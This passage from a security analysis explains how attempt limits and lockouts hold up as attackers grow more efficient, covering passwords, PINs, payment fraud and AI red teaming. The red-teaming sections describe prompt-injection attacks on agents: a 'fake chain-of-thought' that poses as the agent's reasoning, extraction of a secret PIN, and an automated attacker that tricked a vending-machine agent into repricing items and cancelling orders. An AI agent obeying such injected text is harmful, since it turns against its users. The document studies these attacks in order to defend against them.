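If all 100 attempts in a test fail, the result therefore offers almost no assurance about an attacker who also gets 100. To show that this attacker's chance of success is below 1%, the testers need 30,000 attempts without a success, 300 times as many as the attacker gets. At five minutes each, those attempts would take one person 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

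The attempts also have to be different enough to count separately. If a tester sends the same idea in 1,000 slightly different wordings and they all fail, the failures may be closer to one piece of evidence than to 1,000.

Even if attempts are independent, the bound covers only attackers like the ones who took part. Guessing PINs at random, for example, doesn't show how often a thief who starts with 1234 would succeed, and more random guesses would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. If a new attacker needs a tenth as many attempts as the red team (m = 10), 30,000 attempts without a success support a bound of only about 1 in 1,000. They support no bound for an attacker whose method none of the testers thought of. Any safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) that relies on red-team effort has the same gap.

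### Success rates at different numbers of attempts

Anthropic publishes success rates for prompt injection after one attempt and after many. The table compares these rates with those given by the formula for independent attempts, S(k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. The rest come from the Opus 5 system card, which also includes Anthropic's tests of other companies' models.

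| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% at 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | Nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% at 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 | 3% |
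| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% at 15 | 38% |

Success rates for a single attempt greatly understate the risk from a persistent attacker. Against Opus 5, attackers succeeded ten times as often with 15 attempts as with one. But in every row the risk grew more slowly than the formula predicts, because scenarios differ in difficulty, as harmful requests do in the Beta model of jailbreaks. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have reached a 78.6% success rate against Opus 4.6 after only eight attempts.

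The 78.6% figure probably comes from a small sample. 11 out of 14 is 78.6%, and the same kind of test in the Opus 5 card has 14 scenarios. If the figure does come from 14 scenarios, the true share could be anywhere from about 49% to 95%, even if the scenarios are treated as a random sample. The result also depends on what the agent is doing. In a restricted coding environment, no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts.

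In Anthropic's later tests, successful attacks were unevenly spread across scenarios. Shade, an attack program from the security firm Gray Swan, made 200 attempts at each scenario. Against Opus 5 with no extra safeguards, it succeeded in 0.56% of attempts on coding tasks and 0.54% on tasks in a graphical interface. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, Shade would have succeeded at least once in about two thirds of each set. It did so in only 13 of the 40 coding scenarios and one of the 14 graphical-interface scenarios. In that one graphical-interface scenario, about 15 of the 200 attempts worked, or 7.5%. The other 13 each withstood all 200 attempts, which by the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1.5% on the success rate in each.

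A browser test gave professional red-teamers' attacks ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Without safeguards, 3.7% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, all of them in 11 scenarios. Within those 11, more than 40% of attempts worked, so allowing fewer attempts would hardly have helped. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, none of the 1,290 attempts succeeded. Treating the attempts as independent gives an upper bound of 0.23% on the success rate per attempt. But successes cluster by scenario, so it is safer to base the bound on the 129 scenarios. On that basis, up to 2.3% of similar scenarios might still break within ten attempts.

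Small differences between these results can be noise. When Anthropic added a safeguard to Mythos 5, the number of coding scenarios that Shade broke rose from 8 to 11, although the share of successful attempts fell slightly.

In some ways, the tests were easier for the attacker than real life. Anthropic points out that real attackers don't know the exact set-up they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. In the coding test, however, Shade had trained against earlier models, so its results show how well old attacks carry over to Opus 5. A program trained on Opus 5 might do better. The newer Gray Swan benchmark replays 1,130 attacks from a competition, chosen because they worked on many models, without adapting them.

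Prompt injection also makes attempts hard to limit. An attacker can put one malicious page on the public web without logging in to anything, and each agent that reads it gives the attacker another attempt. At a success rate of 0.2%, a page read by 10,000 agents would hijack about 20 of them. Banning the accounts involved wouldn't stop the attacker, because those accounts belong to the victims.

Newer models have done better still. Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on the newer benchmark. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it includes.

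### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

A model with hundreds of millions of users will receive far more queries than any test can include. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes a way to predict how risk grows with the number of queries. The method uses each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model shows an unwanted behaviour when given that query once.

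A pass-or-fail test scores two refused requests the same, even if one had a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through and the other 1 in a billion. A developer can calculate even a very small chance of a particular harmful answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each word in it, without sending the request a billion times.

The forecast then extends the pattern among the riskiest queries, using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The tenth-riskiest, which represents the worst query in every 100, has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸. The riskiest of all has 10⁻⁶. So a tenfold increase in queries shrank the exponent by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If that continues, the forecast is:

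| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 |

In this invented example, the developer would almost certainly see no failures in the test. But someone among the first million users would probably send a query that works about once in 340 tries, so anyone who repeated it could expect to succeed within a few hundred attempts.

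The forecast can fail if the riskiest queries in the test don't follow the same pattern as the riskiest ones in real use. Suppose 1 query in 100,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of missing the trick, and the other queries would give no evidence that it exists. A million queries would include about ten uses of it and about five successes.

The pattern may also bend, as Biroli found with the power law for repeated jailbreak attempts. A few hundred test queries may not reach far enough into the tail for the extreme-value formula to apply. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* suggests testing the fit, adding uncertainty estimates, and updating the forecast with real queries once the model is in use. The highest elicitation probability seen so far would then indicate how close the model is to a failure.

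The forecast's weakest assumption is that future queries will resemble past ones. The study suggests building the test set from earlier usage or a small trial release, which makes sense for ordinary customers. But an attacker looks for queries that nobody has sent before, and a better attacker may find them in far fewer attempts than predicted. The study notes that developers can instead search for rare failures themselves during testing, though this assumes that they search at least as well as the attacker.

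### GPT-Red against human red-teamers

OpenAI has built an unusually strong program for this kind of search. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the program succeeded in 84% of prompt-injection scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, explain how they trained it. They started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as OpenAI spends on the same stage of training for its main models. GPT-Red plays against several defender models, which learn at the same time. Each round goes as follows:

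1. The training system picks a task, a defender and a goal for the attack, such as stealing a password. It also picks one thing that GPT-Red may alter, such as an email or part of a webpage.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defender, sees what happens and revises it. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits a final version.
3. Automated checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and a rejected attack earns nothing.
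4. The defender does the task with the final attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack reaches its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the task.
5. Both models adjust towards whatever earned rewards.

As the defenders learn to resist familiar attacks, GPT-Red has to find new ones. In one of these, called a "fake chain-of-thought", a search result contains a passage that imitates the defender's private reasoning. The defender treats the passage as its own earlier reasoning and follows the instructions in it.

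The difference between 84% and 13% can't be read as a sixfold gain in sample efficiency, because Wallace and colleagues didn't give the two sides equal numbers of attempts. The human attacks came from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. If its 272,000 attempts were spread evenly, each pairing of model and scenario would get about 510, which seems like a generous number for the humans.

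The 13% is most likely the success rate of individual human attacks, though, rather than what the humans achieved with that budget. Wallace and colleagues took environments that already contained a human-written attack, removed it and had a model write a replacement. They compare average success rates, and GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without trying it out first. GPT-Red, however, could test and revise each of its attacks on the defender before the attempt that counted. At 13% per attack, about 13 independent tries would reach 84% with no increase in skill. It would take more tries if some scenarios were harder than others, but a fair part of the gap could come from extra attempts alone.

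Other results in the paper are better evidence of sample efficiency. GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 when both had made the same number of test calls to the defender. In an experiment with a different attacker model, Wallace and colleagues compared independent attempts with attempts that build on earlier replies. Building on replies worked better for the same number of queries, and its advantage grew as that number increased. This comparison separates the effects of learning and volume more cleanly than most jailbreak studies do.

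GPT-Red also often had more information than an outsider would. After a test call, it could sometimes see everything the defender had done and the probability the defender had assigned to each word. Those probabilities can show that a failed attack almost worked, as an image classifier's scores do.

In one example, GPT-Red extracted a secret PIN from a defender by using each reply to narrow down the possibilities. If every reply rules out half of the remaining PINs, 14 questions are enough to find one among 10,000. An attacker at a login page that reveals only whether a complete PIN is right may need up to 10,000 guesses. A limit of three tries would usually stop both attackers, but a limit of 20 would stop only the one at the login page.

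GPT-Red can also learn away from the target. OpenAI had it practise on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 and offering it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order.

Attacks don't always carry over so well from one model to another. Wallace and colleagues took attacks that an early version of GPT-Red had found against one of nine defenders and replayed them on the other eight, where many failed. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks that worked on a Qwen model, whose weights anyone can download, but on none of the closed models. An attacker who practises on a model other than the target may still need many live attempts.

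### What people choose to automate

A much larger comparison of manual and automated attacks comes from Crucible, a platform where users try to break AI systems set up as challenges. Across 30 challenges, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts. Only 5.2% of users, about 87 people, used automation. Automated approaches had a success rate of 69.5%, compared with 47.6% for manual ones.

Those 87 people were volunteers, and someone who can write an attack script probably knows more about AI systems than the average user. If they would also have succeeded 69.5% of the time by hand, automation did not raise their success rate. Users also chose which challenges to automate. Scripts did best on challenges where systematic searching helps, while on some creative challenges people who succeeded by hand were often about five times as fast as scripts. A fair test would assign people at random to work by hand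 or with a program on the same challenges.

The percentages also don't measure how many attempts an attacker needs. They probably count challenges solved, and a script can send far more prompts than a person has the patience to type. A service that allows only ten attempts would remove that advantage. Crucible is better evidence that limits set for a patient human are too high for a program than that programs need fewer attempts.

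### Training a model against its attacker

A developer can turn an automated attacker into a defence by training new models on its attacks. The developer has a large advantage because it can attack its own model as often as its budget allows, without lockouts or bans. A program can routinely make thirty thousand attempts, which would be a huge project for a human team.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks that GPT-Red had generated. Much of the improvement is in resisting direct prompt injection, where a message in the conversation itself tries to override the developer's instructions. Fake chain-of-thought attacks, a type of direct injection, succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and about 4% of the time against GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that 0.05% of all GPT-Red's direct injections succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version. It also found no loss in general ability and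 no increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

These results against GPT-Red are impressive. At a success rate of 0.05% per attempt, an attacker would still have about a 10% chance of succeeding within 200 independent attempts, but a provider could reduce that risk further with an ordinary attempt limit.

The improvement looks smaller when the attacks are less familiar. Wallace and colleagues kept some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, along with whole groups of tasks, out of GPT-5.6's training. The model resisted more than half of these attacks in every group and 89% in the best one. It also resisted all the human attacks from the 2025 competition, though one was initially graded as a success by mistake.

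Anthropic's results on the newer Gray Swan benchmark give more reason to doubt that this training protects against attackers in general. GPT-5.6 Sol failed within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5. Both models faced the same attacks, and although Anthropic was testing a competitor, it had no obvious reason to make GPT-5.6 look worse than GPT-5.5. It used the public versions of OpenAI's models, which may have had extra safeguards. The comparison understates the total benefit of automated red teaming, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-5.5 on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red.

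The most likely explanation is that the training worked well on the kinds of attack GPT-Red favours and less well on others. People wrote the benchmark's attacks, and Gray Swan and its partners selected those that fooled many different models. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that the program is weak at attacks spread over several messages and has limited ability with attacks hidden in images. It also reports that OpenAI will keep using human testers for both.

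Once a developer has trained a model on an attacker's methods, that attacker can no longer test how well the model resists unfamiliar attacks. The 0.05% is a sound measure of how well GPT-5.6 learned to resist GPT-Red, but the rule of three can't convert it into a limit on how often other attackers would succeed. To estimate that limit, OpenAI would need attackers whose methods it hasn't trained on, such as new human testers or a program that another organisation has trained separately. It would need such attackers again after each round of training.

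## How limits degrade as attackers need fewer tries

The seven defences count different things, but each depends on an estimate of how far an attacker gets in k attempts. The table compares that estimate with what trained attackers have since achieved. Each efficiency factor, m, compares an attacker with a different predecessor, so a larger m doesn't mean a weaker defence.

| Defence | One attempt | Attacker the limit was set for | What a learned attacker achieved | Where the gain came from | Bound on any attacker |
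|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password lockouts | A login | Someone who knows nothing about the user | m about 6, compared with a 2016 program | Learning in advance; most of the total success comes from having an old password | Known without personal clues, unknown with them |
| Face matching | A face shown to the camera | A zero-effort impostor | m about 3 | Information about the matcher | Approximate only |
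| Card payments | An authorisation request | Past fraudsters | m about 11 | Information (m about 4 by itself), then learning from refusals | None |
| Image filters | An uploaded image | Ordinary rule-breakers | m between 130 and 510, compared with a 2017 attack | Learning more from each reply, and knowledge of similar classifiers | None |
| Cryptographic chips | One recorded use of the key | A laboratory with a fixed number of recordings | m about 450 on one weakly protected chip | Practice recordings, and more data from each recording | Known in principle, but hard to measure |
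| AI models (jailbreaks) | A prompt | Unknown, since providers keep their limits secret | Harmful answers to 5% to 9% of requests within 24 prompts | Volume, learning and better first prompts | None |
| AI agents (red-team tests) | An attack | Human testers | 84% of scenarios, against 13% for people | Volume and learning, in unknown proportions | None |

Attackers gain much of their advantage before the first live attempt, for instance from an old password or a paid account with the target's face-matching provider. Card payments and image filters are the clearest cases of attackers learning from the system's replies to live attempts.

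### How much a tenfold gain is worth

An attacker with efficiency factor m gets as far in k attempts as the old attacker got in mk:

S_new(k) = S_old(mk).

The effect on the risk depends on the shape of the success curve. With a random six-digit code, every untried value is equally likely, so k different guesses have a k in a million chance of success, whatever their order. No program can improve on those odds, so m stays at 1 unless the code leaks.

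When each attempt has the same small chance p of success, S(k) is close to pk and S_new(k) is close to pmk, so a tenfold gain makes success about ten times as likely. In Biroli's model of repeated jailbreak attempts, success also rises in proportion to the number of attempts while it is still rare.

If S(k) grows as the square root of k, a tenfold gain multiplies success by √10, or about 3.2. In general, if S(k) = y × kʳ, where y and r are constants, an m-fold gain multiplies success by mʳ.

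*On the Economics of Offline Password Cracking* (Blocki, Harsha and Zhou, 2020) lists fitted curves of this kind for ten sets of passwords. Their values of r range from 0.15 to 0.29, so a tenfold gain multiplies success by only 1.4 to 2.

| Success curve | Success within 100 tries | After a tenfold gain | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random six-digit code | 0.01% | 0.01% | None |
| Linear, 1 in 100,000 per try | 0.1% | 1% | 10 times |
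| Square root, 0.1% × √k | 1% | 3.2% | 3.2 times |
| Fit to Yahoo passwords, 2.11% × k^0.2166 | 5.7% | 9.4% | 1.6 times |

For the Yahoo row, the fitted curve gives a success rate of 3.3% within eight guesses, but *Towards a Rigorous Statistical Analysis of Empirical Password Datasets* bounds the true figure between 1.4% and 1.9%, depending on the rules in force when users chose their passwords. The real curve must therefore climb faster than the fitted one at first. Between eight guesses and 262,144, a tenfold gain roughly doubles success. The curve also describes an ideal attacker, so an attacker could do better only with information about individual users. Blocki and colleagues note that guesses aimed at a known person seem to follow a curve of the same form.

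Two points are enough for a rough estimate of r:

r = log(S(k₂) / S(k₁)) / log(k₂ / k₁).

For the thief with a stolen bank card, the figures at three and six tries give an r of 0.43 without the owner's birth date and 0.58 with it, both close to the square-root case. For KNNGuess, the program that starts from an old password, the figures for common users at 10 and 100 tries give an r of only 0.11.

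Where the curve is flat, a better attacker gains little, but a stricter limit also achieves little. On passwords from the gaming site Neopets, cutting the limit from 128 tries to 64 would reduce the ideal attacker's success rate by only 0.49 to 0.58 percentage points.

The success curve for prompt injection seems to flatten too. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports how many submissions teams made before their first success in a prompt-injection contest. The average was 89 against a text classifier and 506 against a language model acting as judge, with standard deviations of 426 and 948. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the standard deviation would be about equal to the average. The much larger spread means some teams or tasks had far better odds than others. A few very slow teams can also pull up the average, so the average of 506 is a poor guide to how many teams a limit of 50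 would have stopped.

### The breaking point

Suppose a defender has a limit of k attempts and attackers become m times as efficient. Cutting the limit to k/m restores the old risk exactly:

S_new(k/m) = S_old(m × k/m) = S_old(k).

This works for a curve of any shape. But if honest users need h tries, the new limit must be at least h, so the defence can absorb a gain only while

k/m ≥ h, or equivalently m ≤ k/h.

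If honest users need 10 tries, defenders can lower a limit of 100 to 10, which offsets at most a tenfold reduction in the tries attackers need. If users need three, lowering a limit of ten to three offsets a reduction by a factor of about 3.3. If users need all three tries under a three-strikes rule, defenders can't lower the limit to offset any reduction.

Password guessing has already used up much of the room for lowering limits. With m at about 6, a limit of 100 attempts would have to fall to 16, which most users would hardly notice, but a limit of ten would have to fall below two. For card payments, with m at about 11, a limit of ten attempts per card would have to fall below one.

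Past the breaking point, the defender can keep the limit at h and accept more risk. For a curve of the form y × kʳ, the risk rises by a factor of

(mh / k)ʳ.

With k = 100, h = 10 and a fortyfold gain, the risk is 4 times the old level if the curve is linear and twice the old level if it follows a square root. With the Yahoo exponent, the risk rises by only about 35%. A limit on guesses at human-chosen passwords therefore fails gradually, though the original risk may already have been too high.

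The value of h is partly a choice, because some users will need one more try whatever the limit is. *AdaptAuth* (2025) describes the usual dilemma as choosing between a limit of three, which locks out many honest users, and a limit of ten, which helps attackers. If a service can tolerate the lockouts from a three-try limit, its h is three. Otherwise its h is higher, and it has less room to respond when attackers improve.

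### Where the model fails

A single value of m is accurate only if the new attacker has the same advantage at every point on the curve, and training can make that advantage uneven. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a language model to attack a smaller one and tested it on 26 harmful requests. The attacker kept getting more successful, but in three runs the variety of its attacks on each request fell by 37% to 39%. If one attack fails, a similar one will probably fail too, so an attacker trained this way may have a large advantage on the first attempt and a small one by the hundredth. Wallace and colleagues saw similar narrowing when they trained an attacker against a single defender, and reduced it by using many defenders.

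The advantage can also depend on the target. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 the same ten data-theft tasks. Both made similar progress on the easier tasks, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Wallace and colleagues measured effort by how much text each attacker generated, so the result doesn't give a value of m, but it suggests that m would be close to 1 for easy targets and much higher for hard ones, which are often the targets that most need a limit's protection.

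**New information.** An attacker who learns something about the victim has a different curve, and no lower limit may be enough to restore the old risk. This happens whenever

S_new(1) > S_old(k).

A thief who knows a cardholder's birth date has a 5.52% chance of guessing the PIN within three tries, so the best first guess must succeed at least 1.84% of the time. Even a limit of one try would leave about 60 times the 0.03% risk of three tries at a random PIN. Limits do even less against an attacker who finds the password itself, because that attacker needs only one login. In an experiment in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, a language model searched half a million emails from the energy company Enron and found more than 600 passwords, with over 95% of its finds correct. A conventional tool found about half as many and was wrong more often.

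**Score cutoffs.** A face matcher or fraud model has two settings, because the cutoff changes p and the limit changes k. While success is rare, the risk is about m × p × k, so the defender can divide the correction between them. If attackers become four times as efficient, a phone could halve its limit from ten tries to five and also halve its false match rate. But a stricter cutoff rejects the owner more often, which raises h. At the rejection rate of 4.4% that Amazon's matcher had for photos from different ages, three independent tries would lock out fewer than 1 owner in 10,000. At 6.3%, the rate with a stricter cutoff, it takes four. (Real rejections tend to repeat, so owners probably need more tries than this.)

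**More accounts.** An attacker with *a* accounts on an AI service gets *a* × *k* attempts unless the provider links the accounts. Ten accounts cancel out a tenfold cut in the limit. When the accounts belong to victims, a flat curve favors spreading guesses across them. With the square-root curve in the table, 100 guesses at one account succeed 1% of the time, which is an average of 0.01 accounts opened. One guess at each of 100 accounts opens an average of 0.1, ten times as many. If the curve were linear, spreading the guesses out would make no difference.

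*Reverse Online Guessing Attacks on PAKE Protocols* (2026) describes an attack on login systems in which the user's device and the server each prove that they know the password without sending it. When the user tries to log in, the attacker pretends to be the server and guesses a password, and the device's response shows whether the guess was right. The real server doesn't see the wrong guesses, so its attempt limit doesn't stop them. To the user, a wrong guess looks like a mistyped password. Once a guess works, the attacker may need only one login to the real server to confirm it. Each guess requires the user to try to log in, which slows the attack.

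### Some automated attacks are wasteful

Automation doesn't guarantee an m above 1. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, point out that GCG, a well-known program for writing jailbreaks, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to produce a short string of text. Almost any limit per account would stop it. They also tested an automated search on a selection of defences and scenarios, where it succeeded 69% of the time. In every case, at least one of the more than 500 people in a contest succeeded.

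The contest pooled the efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that one person beats one program. It is also from 2025, and GPT-Red has since done much better than individual human attacks, though it had more chances to test its attacks. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large amounts of computing power, and their programs got past most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time. This is strong evidence that those defences fail eventually, but it doesn't show how many tries an attacker needs.

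Password research has a similar problem. *MAYA* (2025), a comparison of password-guessing models, found that an older neural network called FLA consistently beat the newer ones. PassGPT, one of the newer models, matched it only after 50 million guesses. Someone who has stolen a site's password database can test that many guesses on their own computer, but no login page would allow it.

These examples are a good reason not to assume a large m just because an attacker uses AI. But they are less reassuring to a defender, because criminals can choose their tools and the limit has to hold against the most efficient one available.

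### Volume may matter more

For many attackers, making more attempts is simpler than making better ones. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports that seven expert red-teamers spent 144 hours writing 2,894 prompt injections, at a cost of about $20,000, and that 386 of the injections worked against at least one model. That comes to 20 attacks an hour, at about $7 each or $52 per success. A program that sent one attack a second would make the same number of attempts in under 50 minutes.

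Criminals also have little reason to care about a failed attempt that costs them nothing. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* makes this argument by calculating an attack's value as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing the attack. If 10% of the attempts fail, the attacker loses only about 10% of the revenue.

This argument is convincing where attempts are nearly free, but an attempt limit makes attackers pay for them. Suppose an attacker pays $1 for each account and gets k attempts before a ban. If S(k) is the chance of succeeding within those attempts, the average cost of a success is $1 / S(k), or $1,000 when S(k) is 0.1%. If S(k) rises linearly with k, a tenfold gain in efficiency reduces that cost to $100, which may make an unprofitable attack profitable. Better attempts therefore make high volume more affordable, and they matter most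 where the limit is working.

### Laboratory gains and real crime

There is much less evidence that criminals use these methods. *Towards a Rigorous Statistical Analysis of Empirical Password Datasets* notes that real attackers more often use the established password-cracking programs John the Ripper and Hashcat. Even on the Crucible platform, few users automated their attacks. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that purely automated approaches had the highest success rate there, at 76.9%, so the effort or skill required probably explains the low take-up more than poor results do.

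Laboratory studies also tend to keep the defence fixed. In tests modelled on a public prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red's success rate fell below 4% against GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. A provider that updates its model changes S_old as well as m, and a limit based on an older model could now be stricter than necessary.

The measured values of m are better read as what a capable attacker could achieve than as what criminals achieve now. Public data can't show how large the gap is, because companies rarely publish how many attempts each successful attack took. For passwords, a defender can partly avoid this problem by setting the limit for an ideal attacker, because that limit won't need revising each time someone builds a better guesser. Most other defences have no comparable bound on what an attacker could achieve, so their limits will need retesting as attackers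 improve.

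## How to re-derive a limit

To replace an inherited number such as three strikes, a defender can work through five steps:

1. Choose T, the highest acceptable chance that an attacker succeeds, and the period it covers.
2. Estimate the success curve S(k). If a bound on every attacker exists, use it. Otherwise use the strongest attacker available and add a margin for better ones.
3. Find the largest k for which S(k) is no more than T.
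4. Measure h, the number of tries that honest users need.
5. If k is at least h, set the limit somewhere between them. If k is smaller than h, no limit will do, and the defender has to change the mechanism.

### Choosing the target and the margin

The period matters because a counter of consecutive failures resets each time the owner logs in, which gives a patient attacker another run of guesses. A website's target should therefore cover the whole life of the account. A thief with a stolen bank card gets only one run, since the owner no longer has the card and can't reset the counter.

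The target also depends on whether the defender is protecting one account or a whole organisation. If T is 1 in 1,000 per account, an attacker who tries every account at a firm with 1,000 employees has a 63% chance of opening at least one. If one account is enough to get into the firm's network, T has to be about 1 in 100,000 to keep that chance to 1%. But Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot estimate that, for an administrator, the damage from guessing attacks stops growing once the attacker has about 10% of accounts. By that estimate, a stricter limit that cuts the attacker's share from 40% to 20% achieves very little.

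For guessed secrets, the defender doesn't need a margin when using the ideal-attacker bound, as long as the attacker has no information about the individual. In other cases, the defender can plan for an attacker M times as efficient as the best one tested by setting the limit to the largest k for which S(M × k) is no more than T.

Past progress gives a rough idea of how large M should be. Label-only attacks on image classifiers needed 130 to 510 times fewer queries in 2026 than in 2017, an improvement of 1.7 to 2 times a year. Password guessers that start from an old password improved about sixfold in ten years, or 1.2 times a year. At those rates, a tenfold margin would last three or four years for an image filter and about thirteen for a login page. But progress can also come in jumps. On the ASCAD chip, the best attack needed 13 traces in 2024 and only one in 2026.

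### How many tries honest users need

The best-known measurement of failed logins is Brostoff and Sasse's, from a university with no lockout. According to *StopGuessing* (Tian, Herley and Schechter, 2018), 386 undergraduates made an average of 34.5 login attempts each over ten weeks, and 9.6% of the attempts failed. More recently, *DALock* used studies of typing errors to estimate that people recall the wrong password 2.4% of the time and mistype 5% of the time, which gives a slightly lower failure rate of about 7.3%.

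An average failure rate alone isn't enough to find h, because a lockout takes several failures in a row. The table shows the chance that an honest user who logs in once a day gets locked out at least once in 180 days. The first two columns of results assume that errors are independent. The last uses the default settings of Tian and colleagues' simulator, in which 2% of logins begin with a typo and each typo has a 67% chance of leading to another.

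| Limit | 7.3% of attempts fail | 9.6% of attempts fail | Typos that repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7% | 15% | 80% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 0.15% | 52% |
| 10 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 9% |

The assumed 67% is probably too pessimistic, since few services could keep operating if they locked out 80% of their users twice a year. But the gap between the columns shows that a service should measure runs of failures before it picks a limit. In *DALock*'s simulation, which also varied how often people log in, raising the limit from three strikes to ten cut the lockout rate from 4% to almost zero.

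A service can also reduce h without helping attackers much. The counter can ignore repeats of the same wrong password, since an attacker gains nothing by repeating a guess, while a user who has forgotten changing a password may keep entering the old one. Tian and colleagues give the example of a mail program that submits an outdated password every five minutes, causing 288 failures a day. NIST also allows services to accept passwords with a few common typing errors, such as an extra space at the end or the wrong case for the first letter.

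### A worked example: a login

Suppose a website wants at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attacker guesses their way into a given account over five years. The attacker can come back at any time, so the site needs a lifetime counter of failed logins that doesn't reset when the owner logs in. The owner's mistakes count towards it too. At the rate Brostoff and Sasse measured, an owner makes about 86 mistakes in five years. An owner who logs in every day and fails 7.3% of the time makes about 144. The lifetime limit therefore has to be at least 150, and preferably a few times higher to allow for owners who mistype more often.

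The next table shows how many guesses a system can allow for each kind of secret and still meet the target. For chosen PINs, the chance that the first guess succeeds is a minimum, calculated from the three-try figures for a stolen wallet. For passwords, it is the share of users who have the most common password. *DALock* puts that share at 0.89% for the games company RockYou, 1.1% for Yahoo and 1.53% for LinkedIn.

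| Secret | Chance that the first guess is right | Guesses allowed | Enough for 150 mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIN the user chose, birth date known | At least 1.84% | 0 | No |
| PIN the user chose | At least 0.48% | 0 | No |
| Password the user chose | About 1% | 0 | No |
| Random four-digit PIN | 0.01% | 10 | No |
| Password that at most 1 in a million users share | At most 0.0001% | 1,000 | Yes |
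| Random six-digit code, new each time | 0.0001% | 1,000 | Yes |
| Passkey | Effectively zero | No practical limit | Yes |

PINs and passwords that people choose without restrictions miss the target even if the site allows only one guess, so the site has to change the mechanism. A random four-digit PIN also misses the target on the site, but it meets the target on a bank card, where a thief gets only one run of guesses. A bank with the same target could allow up to ten tries at a random PIN, more than the usual three.

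*Popularity is Everything* (Schechter, Herley and Mitzenmacher, 2010) proposed letting people choose any password that isn't already too popular. If no password belongs to more than 1 in a million users, k guesses succeed at most k times in a million, however good the guesser is. A site with 100 million users could enforce this by allowing at most 100 people to share a password. The guarantee doesn't cover attackers who have information about the victim. KNNGuess, which starts from an old password, must succeed at least 2% of the time with its best guess, so the number of guesses allowed against it goes back to zero.

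One-time codes pass only if requesting a new code doesn't reset the failure count. NIST requires this for codes sent to a user's phone, because an attacker could otherwise avoid the limit by requesting a new code whenever the count got close to it.

A *passkey* is a secret key that stays on the user's phone or computer. The website sends a random challenge, the device signs it with the key, and the website checks the signature. NIST's minimum key strength for devices that generate one-time codes is 112 bits. A billion guesses at a key that strong would have about a 2 in 10²⁵ chance of success, so the site hardly needs an attempt limit. An attacker would try another way in, such as stealing the phone and guessing its PIN, or using the site's procedure for people who have lost their phone. If that procedure relies on a six-digit code, the limit on that code still matters.

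### A worked example: bans on an AI service

Suppose an AI provider bans an account after f flagged prompts. Each prompt has a chance p of getting a particular kind of dangerous answer, and the provider flags a failed prompt with probability d. The attacker has *a* accounts that the provider can't link. As with a ban at the first flag, the chance that a success comes before the next flag is

q = p / (p + d − pd),

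and the attacker has *a* × f flags to spend, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)^(a × f).

When this is small, it is about a × f × p / d, so halving the chance of a flag helps an attacker as much as doubling the success rate.

The table gives the largest number of flags, across all of an attacker's accounts, that meets a target of 1% per attacker. The attacker in each row is ten times as efficient as the one in the row above. The first row is about the most optimistic case that a red team could support by the rule of three if all 30,000 of its attempts failed.

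| Chance of success per prompt | Half of failed prompts flagged | One in ten flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | None | None |

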